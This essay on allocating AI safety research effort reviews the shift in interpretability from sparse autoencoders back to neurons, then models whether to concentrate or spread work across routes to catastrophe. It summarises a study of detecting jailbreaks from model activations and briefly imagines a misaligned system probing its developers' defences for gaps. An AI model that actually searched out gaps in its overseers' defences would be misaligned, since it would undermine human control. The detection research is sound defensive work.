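Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and penalises using many features at once, so only a few of the f's are nonzero on any given text. Researchers hope that each pattern will then stand for one concept, such as a city or a kind of coding error.

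In 2023, sparse autoencoders looked far better than studying neurons. Anthropic's raters, working with a small model, could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Anthropic expected the remaining obstacle to be engineering more than science. It presented its results in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and one researcher commented that the paper deserved much of the credit for drawing the field, including the researcher's own work, to sparse autoencoders. The gains from adoption followed, as Google DeepMind released ready-made autoencoders for its Gemma models, a public website let people browse the features, and a benchmark scored new variants.

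#### Google DeepMind's test

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know whether the method helped with anything that people cared about for other reasons. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using it to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and reported the results that March. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. If the autoencoder had found the model's real concepts, a detector that used a few of the autoencoder's features should have worked well on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

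Detectors built from the autoencoder's features did worse than the simplest alternative, a linear probe, which is a basic classifier trained directly on the model's activity. The probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activity also did worse than probes trained on the original, so the copy had probably lost relevant information. The features nevertheless helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have exploited.

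Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had similar experiences. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match the method even where it first looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admitted that they had "really wanted SAEs to win" and that early successes kept vanishing when they looked for a strong baseline. Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on the method lower priority, kept it as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, described the team's wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure success.

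#### The return to neurons

Researchers outside Google DeepMind revived work on neurons, more slowly than DeepMind's team had moved away from sparse autoencoders. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence, which Cammarata had helped to produce. That evidence includes a circuit in which a network seemed to spread its representation of a car across unrelated dog neurons, the only published example Cammarata knows of. Cammarata writes that no later part of the network reads that combination back out. On this reading, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that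 both have.

Cammarata estimates that in one language model roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that people do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In a companion study of another model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these descriptions to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage rather than on random text. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

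In November, as part of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Their paper is titled *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron adds the name John both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, though those inputs have little in common. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

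It is too early to say that neurons are the better choice. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, the whole computation could grow too long for anyone to follow.

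Neurons would also fail the test that counted against sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The advantage of neurons over sparse autoencoders is that they are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a second network.

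#### Lock-in or correction

Most of the skills carried over from one method to the next, since both groups study what makes a unit active, what it affects downstream and what happens when they switch it off. Arora and colleagues built a way to trace circuits through neurons, as researchers had been doing with learned features. The habit of testing against simple baselines also carried over, and is probably the most useful result of the episode.

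The trained dictionaries did not carry over, but each one fits a particular model, so most would have lost their value anyway when developers replaced that model. Goodfire retired its own public demonstration of sparse autoencoders in February 2026. The years in which few people looked closely at neurons are a larger loss, though harder to measure. Some of that delay may have been unavoidable, since Cammarata relies on newer models and better tools, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to do work that would have taken people far too long in 2023.

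Parts of the story fit Arthur's model well. One impressive paper gave the method a lead, shared tools made it attractive to newcomers, and for years hardly anyone re-examined the few examples that had turned the field against neurons. But the move away from the method looks nothing like lock-in. Google DeepMind's team reduced its investment about 17 months after Anthropic's paper, while the method was still popular and the team had its own autoencoders to defend. Cammarata publicly rejected a conclusion that had helped shape the field. A minority had kept studying neurons throughout, so later work could build on theirs.

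The field seems to have corrected its over-investment in good time, but to have been slower to correct the belief behind it. It hasn't simply replaced one orthodoxy with another. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still treated neurons as mixtures that researchers have to separate, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects no single tool to win, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

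Teams may also leave a research area too early. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, instead of on fully reverse-engineering models. It has good reasons, including that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. But if neurons turn out to be as readable as Cammarata thinks, two of the leading teams will have moved away from full reverse-engineering just as it became easier.

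This correction was easy to make because a researcher who gives up sparse autoencoders to study neurons keeps the same models, much of the same code and most of the same colleagues. Leaving interpretability to work on pathogen screening or emergency powers means giving up nearly all of that, and the researcher may not find out for years whether the move was a mistake.

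## When increasing returns outweigh a weakest link

If returns within a research area do increase, a planner who concentrates on one route benefits from them but leaves the other routes open. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how steeply returns rise and on how safety on separate routes combines into overall safety. The numbers in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates of real dangers.

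### Three combining rules

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes a city defended by walls. If its chance of holding out depends on the total strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up, so extra work by one builder makes up for laziness in another. If attackers can climb over the lowest section, only the smallest effort counts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this weakest-link rule in 1983, along with the additive rule and a "best shot" rule, which applies when a city has several walls and only the highest matters. The best-shot rule fits rival techniques for blocking the same route, but it doesn't fit efforts to block different routes.

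When efforts add up, the builder with the lowest costs should do all the work. Under the weakest-link rule, Varian finds that the best plan is for all builders to make the same effort, even if their costs differ, because effort above the lowest builder's level achieves nothing.

Multiplying lies between these two rules. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, analyses products that lose much of their value if any one of many tasks goes wrong. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. For routes to catastrophe, the equivalent is

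P(survival) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting through one route. This rule makes the routes complements.

Kremer's best-known result, that firms put their best workers together, applies to an economy with many firms, where a bad firm ruins only its own product. If two workers have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.5, pairing like with like yields 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs yield 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Humanity is in the position of a single firm, and each route is one of its tasks, so this result doesn't support concentration. If a single firm can train two workers to 0.7 each, or one to 0.9 while the other stays at 0.5, the balanced pair is better, at 0.49 against 0.45.

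Which rule applies depends on how catastrophes on different routes are related. In the earlier example, each of three routes has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

- If at most one of the catastrophes can happen, their chances add up to 30 percent. Closing one route lowers the total to 20 percent.
- If they are independent, as the earlier calculation assumed, the chances of survival multiply. The total is about 27 percent, or 19 percent after people close one route.
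- If they would all happen in the same circumstances, the total is only 10 percent, and it stays at 10 percent after people close one route. This could be the case if a reckless government would leave every route open and a careful one would close them all.

The weakest-link rule therefore gives the lowest total danger and the least reason to work on one route alone. Adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer when every danger is small, but their answers differ more as the dangers grow.

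### How steeply returns must rise

Economists have a formula that covers all three rules and the cases in between. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use it to study how people contribute to something that benefits everyone. For two equally important areas that produce y₁ and y₂, overall safety S is

S = (½·y₁^ρ + ½·y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well progress in one area makes up for a lack of it in the other. If σ is infinite, S is the ordinary average of y₁ and y₂, which ranks plans the same way as their sum. As σ approaches 1, S approaches √(y₁·y₂), which ranks plans the same way as their product. As σ approaches 0, S approaches the smaller of y₁ and y₂.

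Now suppose each area produces x^a from x units of effort, so returns increase if a is greater than 1. Nobody has done any work yet, and the planner has X units.

1. If everything goes to one area, the other produces nothing. For σ above 1, S is (½)^(1/ρ) · X^a.
2. If each area gets half, both produce (X/2)^a, so S is (½)^a · X^a.
3. Concentration wins if (½)^(1/ρ) is larger than (½)^a, which means that a must exceed 1/ρ, or σ/(σ − 1).

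An uneven split never beats both putting everything into one area and splitting equally. S depends on the sum of x₁^(aρ) and x₂^(aρ). If the exponent aρ is above 1, that sum is largest when one area gets everything, and if it is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the areas share equally. The same condition applies with more than two areas.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Concentration wins if a is above |
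|---|---|
| Infinite (adding) | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 (multiplying) or less | no value is high enough |

Say σ is 2 and the budget is 100. If a is 1.5, each area has strongly increasing returns, but an even split still gives a higher S (about 354) than putting everything into one area (250). If a is 2, both plans give 2,500. If a is 3, putting everything into one area gives 250,000, while an even split gives 125,000.

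When σ is 1 or less, S is zero if either area produces nothing. (Cornes and Hartley adopt this as a convention for σ below 1, to keep the formula continuous.) Raising a makes the favoured area more productive, but S stays at zero if the other area has no output. An even split is then the best plan for every a.

For a given estimate of a, concentration requires the areas to substitute for each other easily enough that σ exceeds a/(a − 1). In the earlier example of a growing field, knowledge eventually rose with the 1.5th power of the number of researchers, so σ would have to exceed 3. The density of computer chips rose with roughly the 4.8th power, so σ would have to exceed only about 1.26. Even returns that steep would not be enough if the areas combine by multiplying.

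The derivation assumes that the areas are identical and that nobody has worked on either. If other people have already put 60 units into one area and none into the other, and σ is 1, a planner with 40 units should put all 40 into the neglected area to balance the field. The right division for a small contributor can therefore differ completely from the right one for everyone together.

Making every route equally safe can also require very unequal effort. If reaching a certain level of safety takes 50 units of effort for misalignment and 5 for misuse, a planner who has 55 units and follows the weakest-link rule should put 91 percent of them into alignment. So a field in which nine out of ten people work on alignment isn't necessarily neglecting the other routes.

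### Percentages and percentage points

The result for a σ of 1 is so harsh because the neglected area produced nothing. There is usually some chance of surviving a danger that nobody works on, since it may turn out to be smaller than people feared, or ordinary commercial and legal pressures may contain it. So it is more realistic to start with a chance of survival p(0) above zero and ask how much work on the area raises it.

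If chances multiply, the planner wants p(x₁)·p(x₂) to be as large as possible. That is the same as maximising log p(x₁) + log p(x₂), since the logarithm turns a product into a sum. Everything that holds for adding p therefore holds here for adding log p, and concentration needs increasing returns in log p. The condition for log p to curve upwards is

p″ · p > (p′)²

where p′ is what the next unit of effort adds to p, and p″ is how fast that amount is rising. Increasing returns in the ordinary sense only require p″ to be above zero, which is easier to meet.

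For concentration to win, each further unit of effort has to raise the chance of survival by a larger percentage than the last one did. Suppose two routes each start with a 0.50 chance of survival, and there are two units of effort to allocate. The first unit on a route raises its chance to 0.55, and the second raises it to 0.602. Returns increase, since the first unit adds 5 percentage points and the second adds 5.2. But putting both units on one route gives 0.602 × 0.50 = 0.301, while putting one on each gives 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so spreading is better. The two plans tie if the second unit raises the route to 0.605, a gain of 10 percent for each unit, and concentration wins only if the second unit raises it further.

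This gives a simple way to compare concentration with an even split between two identical routes. If the routes' contributions add, concentration is better when the second half of the budget, spent on the same route, would add more percentage points than the first half. If they multiply, concentration is better when the second half would bring a larger percentage increase than the first.

### A worked example

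Let the chance of getting through each of two routes be

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 · x² / (x² + 100)

Fixed costs and unknown thresholds can produce an S-shaped curve like this one. With no effort, the chance is 0.5. Ten units of effort raise it to 0.7, half of the possible gain, and no amount of effort raises it above 0.9.

With a budget of 10, concentrating brings one route to 0.7 and leaves the other at 0.5, for a product of 0.350. Splitting brings both to 0.58, for a product of 0.336. Concentrating is slightly better because the first five units on a route raise its chance by 16 percent and the next five raise it by almost 21 percent. With a budget of 20, concentrating gives 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 and splitting gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Splitting is better in this case because the first ten units on a route raise its chance by 40 percent and the next ten raise it by only 17 percent.

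The table gives the chance of surviving both routes under each rule. For adding, it assumes that the two catastrophes cannot both happen, so the chance of survival is p₁ + p₂ − 1.

| Budget | Adding (one route / even split) | Multiplying (one route / even split) | Minimum (one route / even split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 / 0.160 | 0.350 / 0.336 | 0.500 / 0.580 |
| 13 | 0.251 / 0.238 | 0.376 / 0.383 | 0.500 / 0.619 |
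| 20 | 0.320 / 0.400 | 0.410 / 0.490 | 0.500 / 0.700 |
| 40 | 0.376 / 0.640 | 0.438 / 0.672 | 0.500 / 0.820 |

Concentration is better up to a budget of about 14.1 (the square root of 200) under adding, and up to about 12.1 under multiplying. Under the minimum it is never better, because the neglected route stays at 0.5. With a budget of 13, two planners who agree about every danger and every returns curve would therefore still choose differently if one adds and the other multiplies.

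These limits are well beyond the range in which returns increase. On this curve, each unit adds more percentage points than the last only up to about 5.8 units, and a larger percentage only up to about 4.9. An area can be past its steepest point and still be the best place for the entire budget. Concentration is still better at 12 units, for example, because a planner who divides the money has to pay for the slow early part of the curve twice.

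The result depends only on the size of the budget relative to the difficulty of the problem. Ten units of effort achieve half of the possible gain on one route, so when the gains from the two routes are multiplied, concentration is better as long as the whole field has less than about 1.2 times that effort. If alignment needed a thousand people to get halfway, the limit would be about 1,200 people across both routes.

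The limit also depends on how safe the routes are to begin with. If the chance of surviving each route starts at 0.9 and can rise to 0.98, the limit under multiplying is 13.8, nearly the same as under adding. If each chance starts at 0.1 and can rise to 0.9, the limit is only 7.3, and it falls to zero as the starting chance does. People who think every route is very dangerous have more reason to spread their effort than people who think each danger is modest, because surviving one route is worth little if the other will almost certainly be fatal. Great danger is nonetheless often given as a reason to focus.

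With more routes, the best plan can be to cover only some of them. If there are three routes on the same curve and a budget of 20, putting the whole budget into one route gives 0.205, splitting it between two gives 0.245, and splitting it among all three gives 0.242.

Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource Allocation*, study the general form of this problem, dividing a fixed budget among several projects whose returns first increase and then diminish. They point out that such returns are common when the output is a probability, such as the chance that a research project succeeds. A small enough budget should go to a single project. Above that level, the amount a project should get can jump, and can even fall, as the total budget grows. This happens in the worked example under multiplying, where one route should get all of a 12-unit budget but only 6.5 units of a 13-unit budget.

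Following that advice exactly would mean moving nearly half of the field's researchers as soon as the budget passed the limit, and researchers lose a good deal when they change subject. The planner can avoid most of the move by keeping 12 units on the first route and putting the next 8 on the second. At a budget of 20, this gives a 0.483 chance of survival, compared with 0.490 for an even split.

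#### An all-or-nothing threshold

Now suppose that 10 units raise a route from 0.5 to 0.9, fewer than 10 do nothing, and more than 10 add nothing further. If the two routes multiply, concentrating a budget of 10 on one route gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while splitting it evenly leaves both at 0.5 and gives 0.25. This favors concentration much more strongly than the smooth curve did. But the advantage lasts only until the budget reaches 20, when an even split gives 0.81 and concentrating still gives 0.45.

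Between these extremes, a steeper S-shaped curve raises the limit. If x⁴ and 10,000 replace x² and 100, concentration wins under multiplying up to a budget of about 18, compared with 12.1 for the original curve and 20 for the pure threshold.

If the weakest route determines the result, a budget between 10 and 20 achieves nothing however the planner divides it, because at least one route stays at 0.5. Someone who believes in both a strict weakest link and high thresholds should therefore prioritize raising the total budget over arguing about how to divide it.

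Multiplying produces a milder version of the same effect. With three such routes, the chance of survival is 0.125 if nobody does anything. Securing one route raises it to 0.225, securing two raises it to 0.405, and securing all three raises it to 0.729. The first 10 units add 10 percentage points and the last 10 add 32. So the field as a whole can get increasing returns from covering more routes, although people usually treat increasing returns as a reason to concentrate.

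### One route after another

So far the planner has had a single budget to divide once. In practice people work over many years, and they could finish one route before moving on to the next. They would then benefit from increasing returns on each route without leaving any of them open permanently.

Development economists had a similar dispute about poor countries. Supporters of a "big push" argued that many industries had to grow at once because each depended on the others. Albert Hirschman argued for starting with a few leading industries whose growth would stimulate the rest. In *Unbalanced growth*, Krishna and Pérez (2005) define leading sectors as those that most raise the profits other sectors can make from industrialising. They show that subsidising these sectors in sequence makes the country better off, provided it doesn't discount the future too strongly. If safety work addresses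 routes to catastrophe in sequence, the chance that disaster strikes before the later stages has much the same effect as discounting.

Suppose a field has 5 units of effort a year for four years, both routes follow the curve from the worked example, and earlier work keeps its value. One plan spends two years on the first route and two on the second. The other splits each year's effort equally between the two. The table shows the chance of survival if both dangers arrive at the end of a given year.

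| Dangers arrive after | Multiplying (in turn / together) | Minimum (in turn / together) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.290 / 0.274 | 0.500 / 0.524 |
| 2 years | 0.350 / 0.336 | 0.500 / 0.580 |
| 3 years | 0.406 / 0.415 | 0.580 / 0.644 |
| 4 years | 0.490 / 0.490 | 0.700 / 0.700 |

Both plans end with the same result, so the order of work matters only if the dangers come early. If the routes are combined by multiplying, working on them in turn is slightly better on average (0.384 against 0.379), assuming the dangers are equally likely to come in any year. If they are combined by taking the minimum, working on both together is better at every date before the last.

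The dangers may arrive at different times. Suppose misuse becomes dangerous after one year and misalignment after four, and the chance of avoiding both is the product of the chances of avoiding each. If everybody works on alignment from the start, that chance is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. If everybody spends the first year on misuse and the next three on alignment, it is 0.58 × 0.777, or about 0.45. The year spent on misuse lowers the chance of avoiding misalignment by only about 4 percentage points, because by then alignment is on the flat part of its curve. A planner who knows the dates should usually deal with the nearer danger first, even if the later one is harder to solve. A planner who gets the dates wrong may still be working on one danger when the other causes a catastrophe.

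Some dangers are present every month rather than on a single date. Suppose two routes to catastrophe each carry a 2 percent chance a month until they are closed, and closing one takes the whole field 12 months. If the field closes them in turn, the first is open for 12 months and the second for 24, for a total of 36 months of danger. If it splits evenly between them and works on each at half speed, both are open for 24 months, for a total of 48. The chance of surviving the two years is 48 percent if the field works in turn and 38 percent if it splits. Working in turn is better here even though the second route gets no attention for the first year.

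That advantage depends on unfinished work giving no protection. If the danger on a route falls steadily while people work on it, the two plans are about equally good. If the early work removes most of the danger, starting on both routes at once is better.

When the routes differ, the best order depends on how much danger people remove per month of work, so the largest danger doesn't always come first. Suppose misalignment carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe a month and takes 24 months to eliminate, while misuse carries 1 percent a month and takes 6. Starting with misuse gives a 38 percent chance of surviving the 30 months, compared with 36 percent for starting with misalignment, because people can eliminate misuse so much faster.

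*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* helps clarify which dangers can wait by separating risk that builds up each month a system is in use from risk that comes with each increase in capability. Slowing capability research adds to the monthly risk, because people spend more months exposed at each level, but doesn't change the risk from each increase. If the second route addresses dangers that come mostly from new capabilities, a laboratory could stop advancing capabilities while researchers finish the first route and start on the second. If those dangers come from systems already in use, which give criminals new opportunities every month, a pause doesn't prevent the harm from leaving the second route until later.

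The paper also concludes that the share of customers' computing power diverted to safety should be largest in the early months, because knowledge gained early protects people for the rest of the dangerous period. In its main scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, extra safety work on this schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is instead 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumed risks, and the model includes only one danger, the loss of human control. If there are several routes to catastrophe, the paper's reasoning doesn't clearly support working on them one at a time, because working on one first delays knowledge about the others.

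Comparisons with industry can make working in sequence look safer than it is. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers who notice a mistake discard the item before anyone wastes more effort on it. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A spoiled painting wasted some time and materials, but the workshop could begin another.

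Defenders in computer security can get the same kind of second chance. Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces 25 possible attacks. The attacker always uses the cheapest one still open, but the defender doesn't know exactly which that is. British banks were in this position when they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without a card present. In the model, a moderately uncertain defender who must choose all defences at once pays for 12. One who can add more later starts with 9 and waits to see where attacks come. The second defender suffers attacks in 6.1 percent of rounds instead of 2.4 percent, but the return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 percent.

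This is sensible because each attack costs the defender only 2.5 percent of the asset's value. A similar approach could work for small-scale misuse of AI, where incidents show which safeguards are missing, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to add the next defence.

### Choosing between the rules

Böhme and Moore's account of card fraud suggests that the weakest-link rule is most plausible when an intelligent opponent looks for the easiest way in. The rule may fit misuse quite well, and also a misaligned system capable enough to search for gaps in its developers' defences. It less clearly applies across separate routes to harm, such as misuse and misalignment, because a terrorist who fails to make a pathogen doesn't respond by causing an AI system to become misaligned.

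A common cause could also make the weakest-link rule apply. If competent institutions would prevent every kind of catastrophe and incompetent ones would prevent none, the catastrophes would tend to happen in the same circumstances. But preventing one kind of catastrophe can also make another more likely. Strict central control of AI, for example, might reduce misuse but make it easier for a small group to seize power. People would then face one danger in the circumstances where they avoid the other, which brings the rule for combining the risks closer to addition.

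Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons from the others, even if it fails more often, and that developers should be more cautious when their techniques share weaknesses. That advice concerns layers of protection on one route, where a shared weakness makes catastrophe more likely. Between routes, a shared cause makes catastrophe less likely, as in the case where three dangers of 10 percent added up to only 10 percent. Estimates of how safety techniques fail together therefore do not settle the matter. A planner would need separate evidence about how the routes are related, and there is very little of it.

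The real combination could also be a mixture, as Varian notes is the case for many systems. Perhaps every route needs some minimum of work, beyond which progress on one can partly make up for a lack of progress on another. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links*, which uses weak links to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others, warns that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than expected because people find substitutes. How far that is true of AI safety depends partly on spillovers between routes. The steepness of returns is equally uncertain. Kremer treats whether returns to the quality of a whole workforce increase or decrease as an empirical question, with different answers in different industries.

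A planner can still make some decisions without knowing the rule. In the worked example, all three rules favour an even split at a budget of 20 or more, so the choice of rule matters only when effort is scarce. With a budget of 10, concentrating gains 1.4 percentage points if the routes are independent and loses 8 if the weakest-link rule holds. A planner deciding between those two rules should therefore split the budget if the weakest-link rule has more than about a 15 percent chance of being right. If the choice is instead between the weakest-link rule and adding, where concentrating gains 4 points, the cutoff is one in three. These cutoffs don't apply with the all-or-nothing threshold, because at a budget of 10 concentrating gains 20 points if the routes are independent and loses nothing under the weakest-link rule.

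## Specialised people in a balanced field

A planner can divide a field's effort between routes, but a researcher has one career, and changing subject is difficult. Hendrycks and Woodside argued in 2022 that the field as a whole should diversify but accepted that individuals may do best to specialise, and the two positions are compatible.

Suppose two researchers could work on two routes, and each researcher's progress on a route equals the square of the share of their time they spend on it. If both split their time equally, each makes a quarter of a unit of progress on each route, for a total of one unit. If each works full-time on a different route, they make one unit of progress on each, for a total of two. If both work full-time on the same route, the total is still two, but the other route gets nothing. Specialising therefore doubles their total progress, whether they choose the same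 route or different ones.

The answer changes if the researchers make each other more productive. If progress on a route were the square of the total time they both spent on it, working on the same route would yield four units. The case for concentrating a field therefore has to rest on what researchers gain from having more colleagues on their route, such as shared tools and mentors. An alignment researcher with ten years' experience is far better than a newcomer, which is a good reason for that researcher to stay but has no bearing on how many others should join.

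Specialisation and fixed costs also give an organisation reasons to grow. Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quoted in the replies to Saulius Šimčikas's *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), argues that the fifth employee of a small charity can easily add more than the fourth. A charity's only employee has to do everything, while a larger charity can hire specialists. Some staffing needs also stay fixed as an organisation grows, just as an aircraft needs as many pilots for 100 passengers as for 200. An organisation can grow by taking on a second route if that route can use the same accountants, computers and software.

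A large funder should usually specialise much less than the people it pays. If it provides half the money in a field, it largely determines how the field is divided, so it cannot treat that division as given. A small funder can reasonably support a single approach, as long as others are paying for the rest.

### The division of labour

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) models a team that has to carry out every one of a large number of tasks, and whose output equals its output on the task it does worst. This weakest-link rule is the least favourable of all to concentration, yet if there are no coordination costs, the members still do best to specialise as narrowly as they can. Each takes an equal share of the tasks, so together they cover all of them.

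Specialising raises output because people get more practice at each task. If four people divide the tasks equally, each has four times as long for each task as someone doing all of them alone. They spend some of that time learning the task, which makes the rest of their time more productive, so output on each task rises more than fourfold. If it rises eightfold, output per person doubles.

Larger teams also cost more to coordinate. Members may shirk, hold out for a bigger share or mislead one another, and their separate pieces of work may not fit together. Becker and Murphy write net output per person as

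y = K·n^θ − λ·n^β

where n is the size of the team, K grows with general knowledge, θ measures how much practice pays, and λ and β describe the cost of coordination. If K is 10, θ is 0.5, and λ and β are both 1, someone working alone produces 9 units. In a team of 25 each member produces 25, which is the maximum, and in a team of 100 the cost of coordination uses up everything the members produce. A hundred people therefore do best as four teams of 25.

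The model doesn't require those four teams to work on the same route. If the division of labour were the only source of increasing returns, a field large enough for several full teams could cover several routes without losing anything. But the model leaves out whatever teams learn from one another's published results, so it can't rule out increasing returns for a field as a whole.

The model also suggests how to divide work between specialists. Historians could become more expert by studying only a few years each, but they would constantly need to consult colleagues who studied the years before and after. They reduce this need by choosing longer, more self-contained periods. Routes to catastrophe are also fairly self-contained, since someone drafting a law on emergency powers rarely needs to know how a laboratory screens orders for DNA.

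Most paediatricians don't specialise in particular diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would otherwise have to visit several specialists to find out. AI safety probably needs some generalists for the same reason. When a new system behaves strangely, somebody has to work out which danger the behaviour points to before a specialist can help.

Becker and Murphy expect specialisation to increase as knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent in the United States when they wrote. If safety research follows the same course, experts on one route will become less able to stand in for experts on another, and the field will have to recruit separately for each route it wants to cover.

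### Specialising in a skill or in a route

Evidence that individual scientists benefit from specialising is weaker than one might expect. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2019), in *Diversification versus specialization in scientific research*, studied the papers that 17,698 Italian science professors published from 2004 to 2008. They defined each professor's core field as the subject category in which that professor published the most papers. They compared citations to papers inside and outside the core field, adjusting for the usual number of citations in each subject and year.

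For only 51.1 percent of the professors, the median paper inside the core field had more impact than the median paper outside it, although the overall difference was statistically significant. The share ranged from 57.1 percent in chemistry to 46.1 percent in industrial and information engineering.

The most-cited paper was in the core field for 61.4 percent of professors. This probably isn't an advantage for specialisation, though Abramo and colleagues regard it as a striking one. Professors write more papers in their core field by definition, with a median of eight inside it and four outside. If every paper had the same chance of being its author's most cited, roughly two thirds of the most-cited papers would be in the core field.

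These results look milder than the penalty for researchers who move far from their recent work, but the two studies measure different things. A researcher can publish outside their core field without using a new skill. For example, one physicist in the Italian data published 33 of 58 papers in optics journals and others in journals on medical imaging and post-harvest crop storage, where the same optical methods were probably useful.

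A safety researcher can likewise specialise in a skill that is useful on several routes, such as securing data centres or building detectors, rather than in a single route.

### Where the next person should go

A newcomer who does have to choose should start from what others are already doing. In the earlier worked example, x units of effort gave a route a survival chance of

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 · x² / (x² + 100)

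and the chances for two routes multiplied. Suppose other people have put 12 units into one route and half a unit into the other, and that a unit stands for ten researchers. The crowded route then has 120 people and a survival chance of 0.736, and the neglected one has 5 people and a chance of 0.501. The chance of surviving both is about 0.369. The table shows by what percentage new researchers would raise that joint chance.

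| New researchers | All join the crowded route | All join the neglected route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 18.3% |

One person does about two and a half times as much good on the crowded route as on the neglected one. The two routes are equal for a group of about 16, and fifty people do more than twice as much good on the neglected route. So the right choice depends on how many people can be placed together, even if everyone agrees about the dangers and the returns curves. If returns diminished from the start, the neglected route would be better even for one person.

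If fifty newcomers chose one at a time, looking only at the current numbers, they would all join the crowded route. Each would make the best choice available to one person, but together they would achieve less than half of what they could have. So a funder who can hire all fifty should give different advice from a careers adviser who talks to them one by one.

A newcomer also has to consider what others are about to do. Once the neglected route has about 14 people, the next person does more good there than on the crowded route, so someone who knows that nine others will join the five already there anyway should join too. But if well-informed people with the same aims have all avoided a route, they may know something the newcomer doesn't.

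Moving people who already work on the crowded route is harder to justify, because that route loses their work. In this example, transferring fewer than about 29 people lowers the joint chance of survival. Moving 50 raises it only from 36.9 to 37.4 percent, and if those who moved became even a tenth less effective, no transfer would help. The number of people in this field is close to the point where concentrating and splitting are equally good, so the gain from a transfer is bound to be small. A larger field would gain more, but placing newcomers would still sacrifice less than moving existing workers.

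### Can a cause be too neglected?

Effective altruists have debated much the same problem when choosing between causes. Šimčikas found several animal-welfare problems that seemingly nobody worked on, including the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first saw this neglect as a reason to work on them. But the first people to work on such a problem have no earlier knowledge to build on and no mentors, and they have to persuade donors who have never heard of the problem to care about it. By contrast, someone who wants to support suicide hotlines can fund an existing organisation, perhaps in a country where costs are lower.

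Šimčikas called this only a minor argument against new causes, because trying one also shows how promising it is. The same reasoning can even favour a new cause. People who see no immediate way to make progress on a problem should still ask how much they could achieve once someone has done the set-up work.

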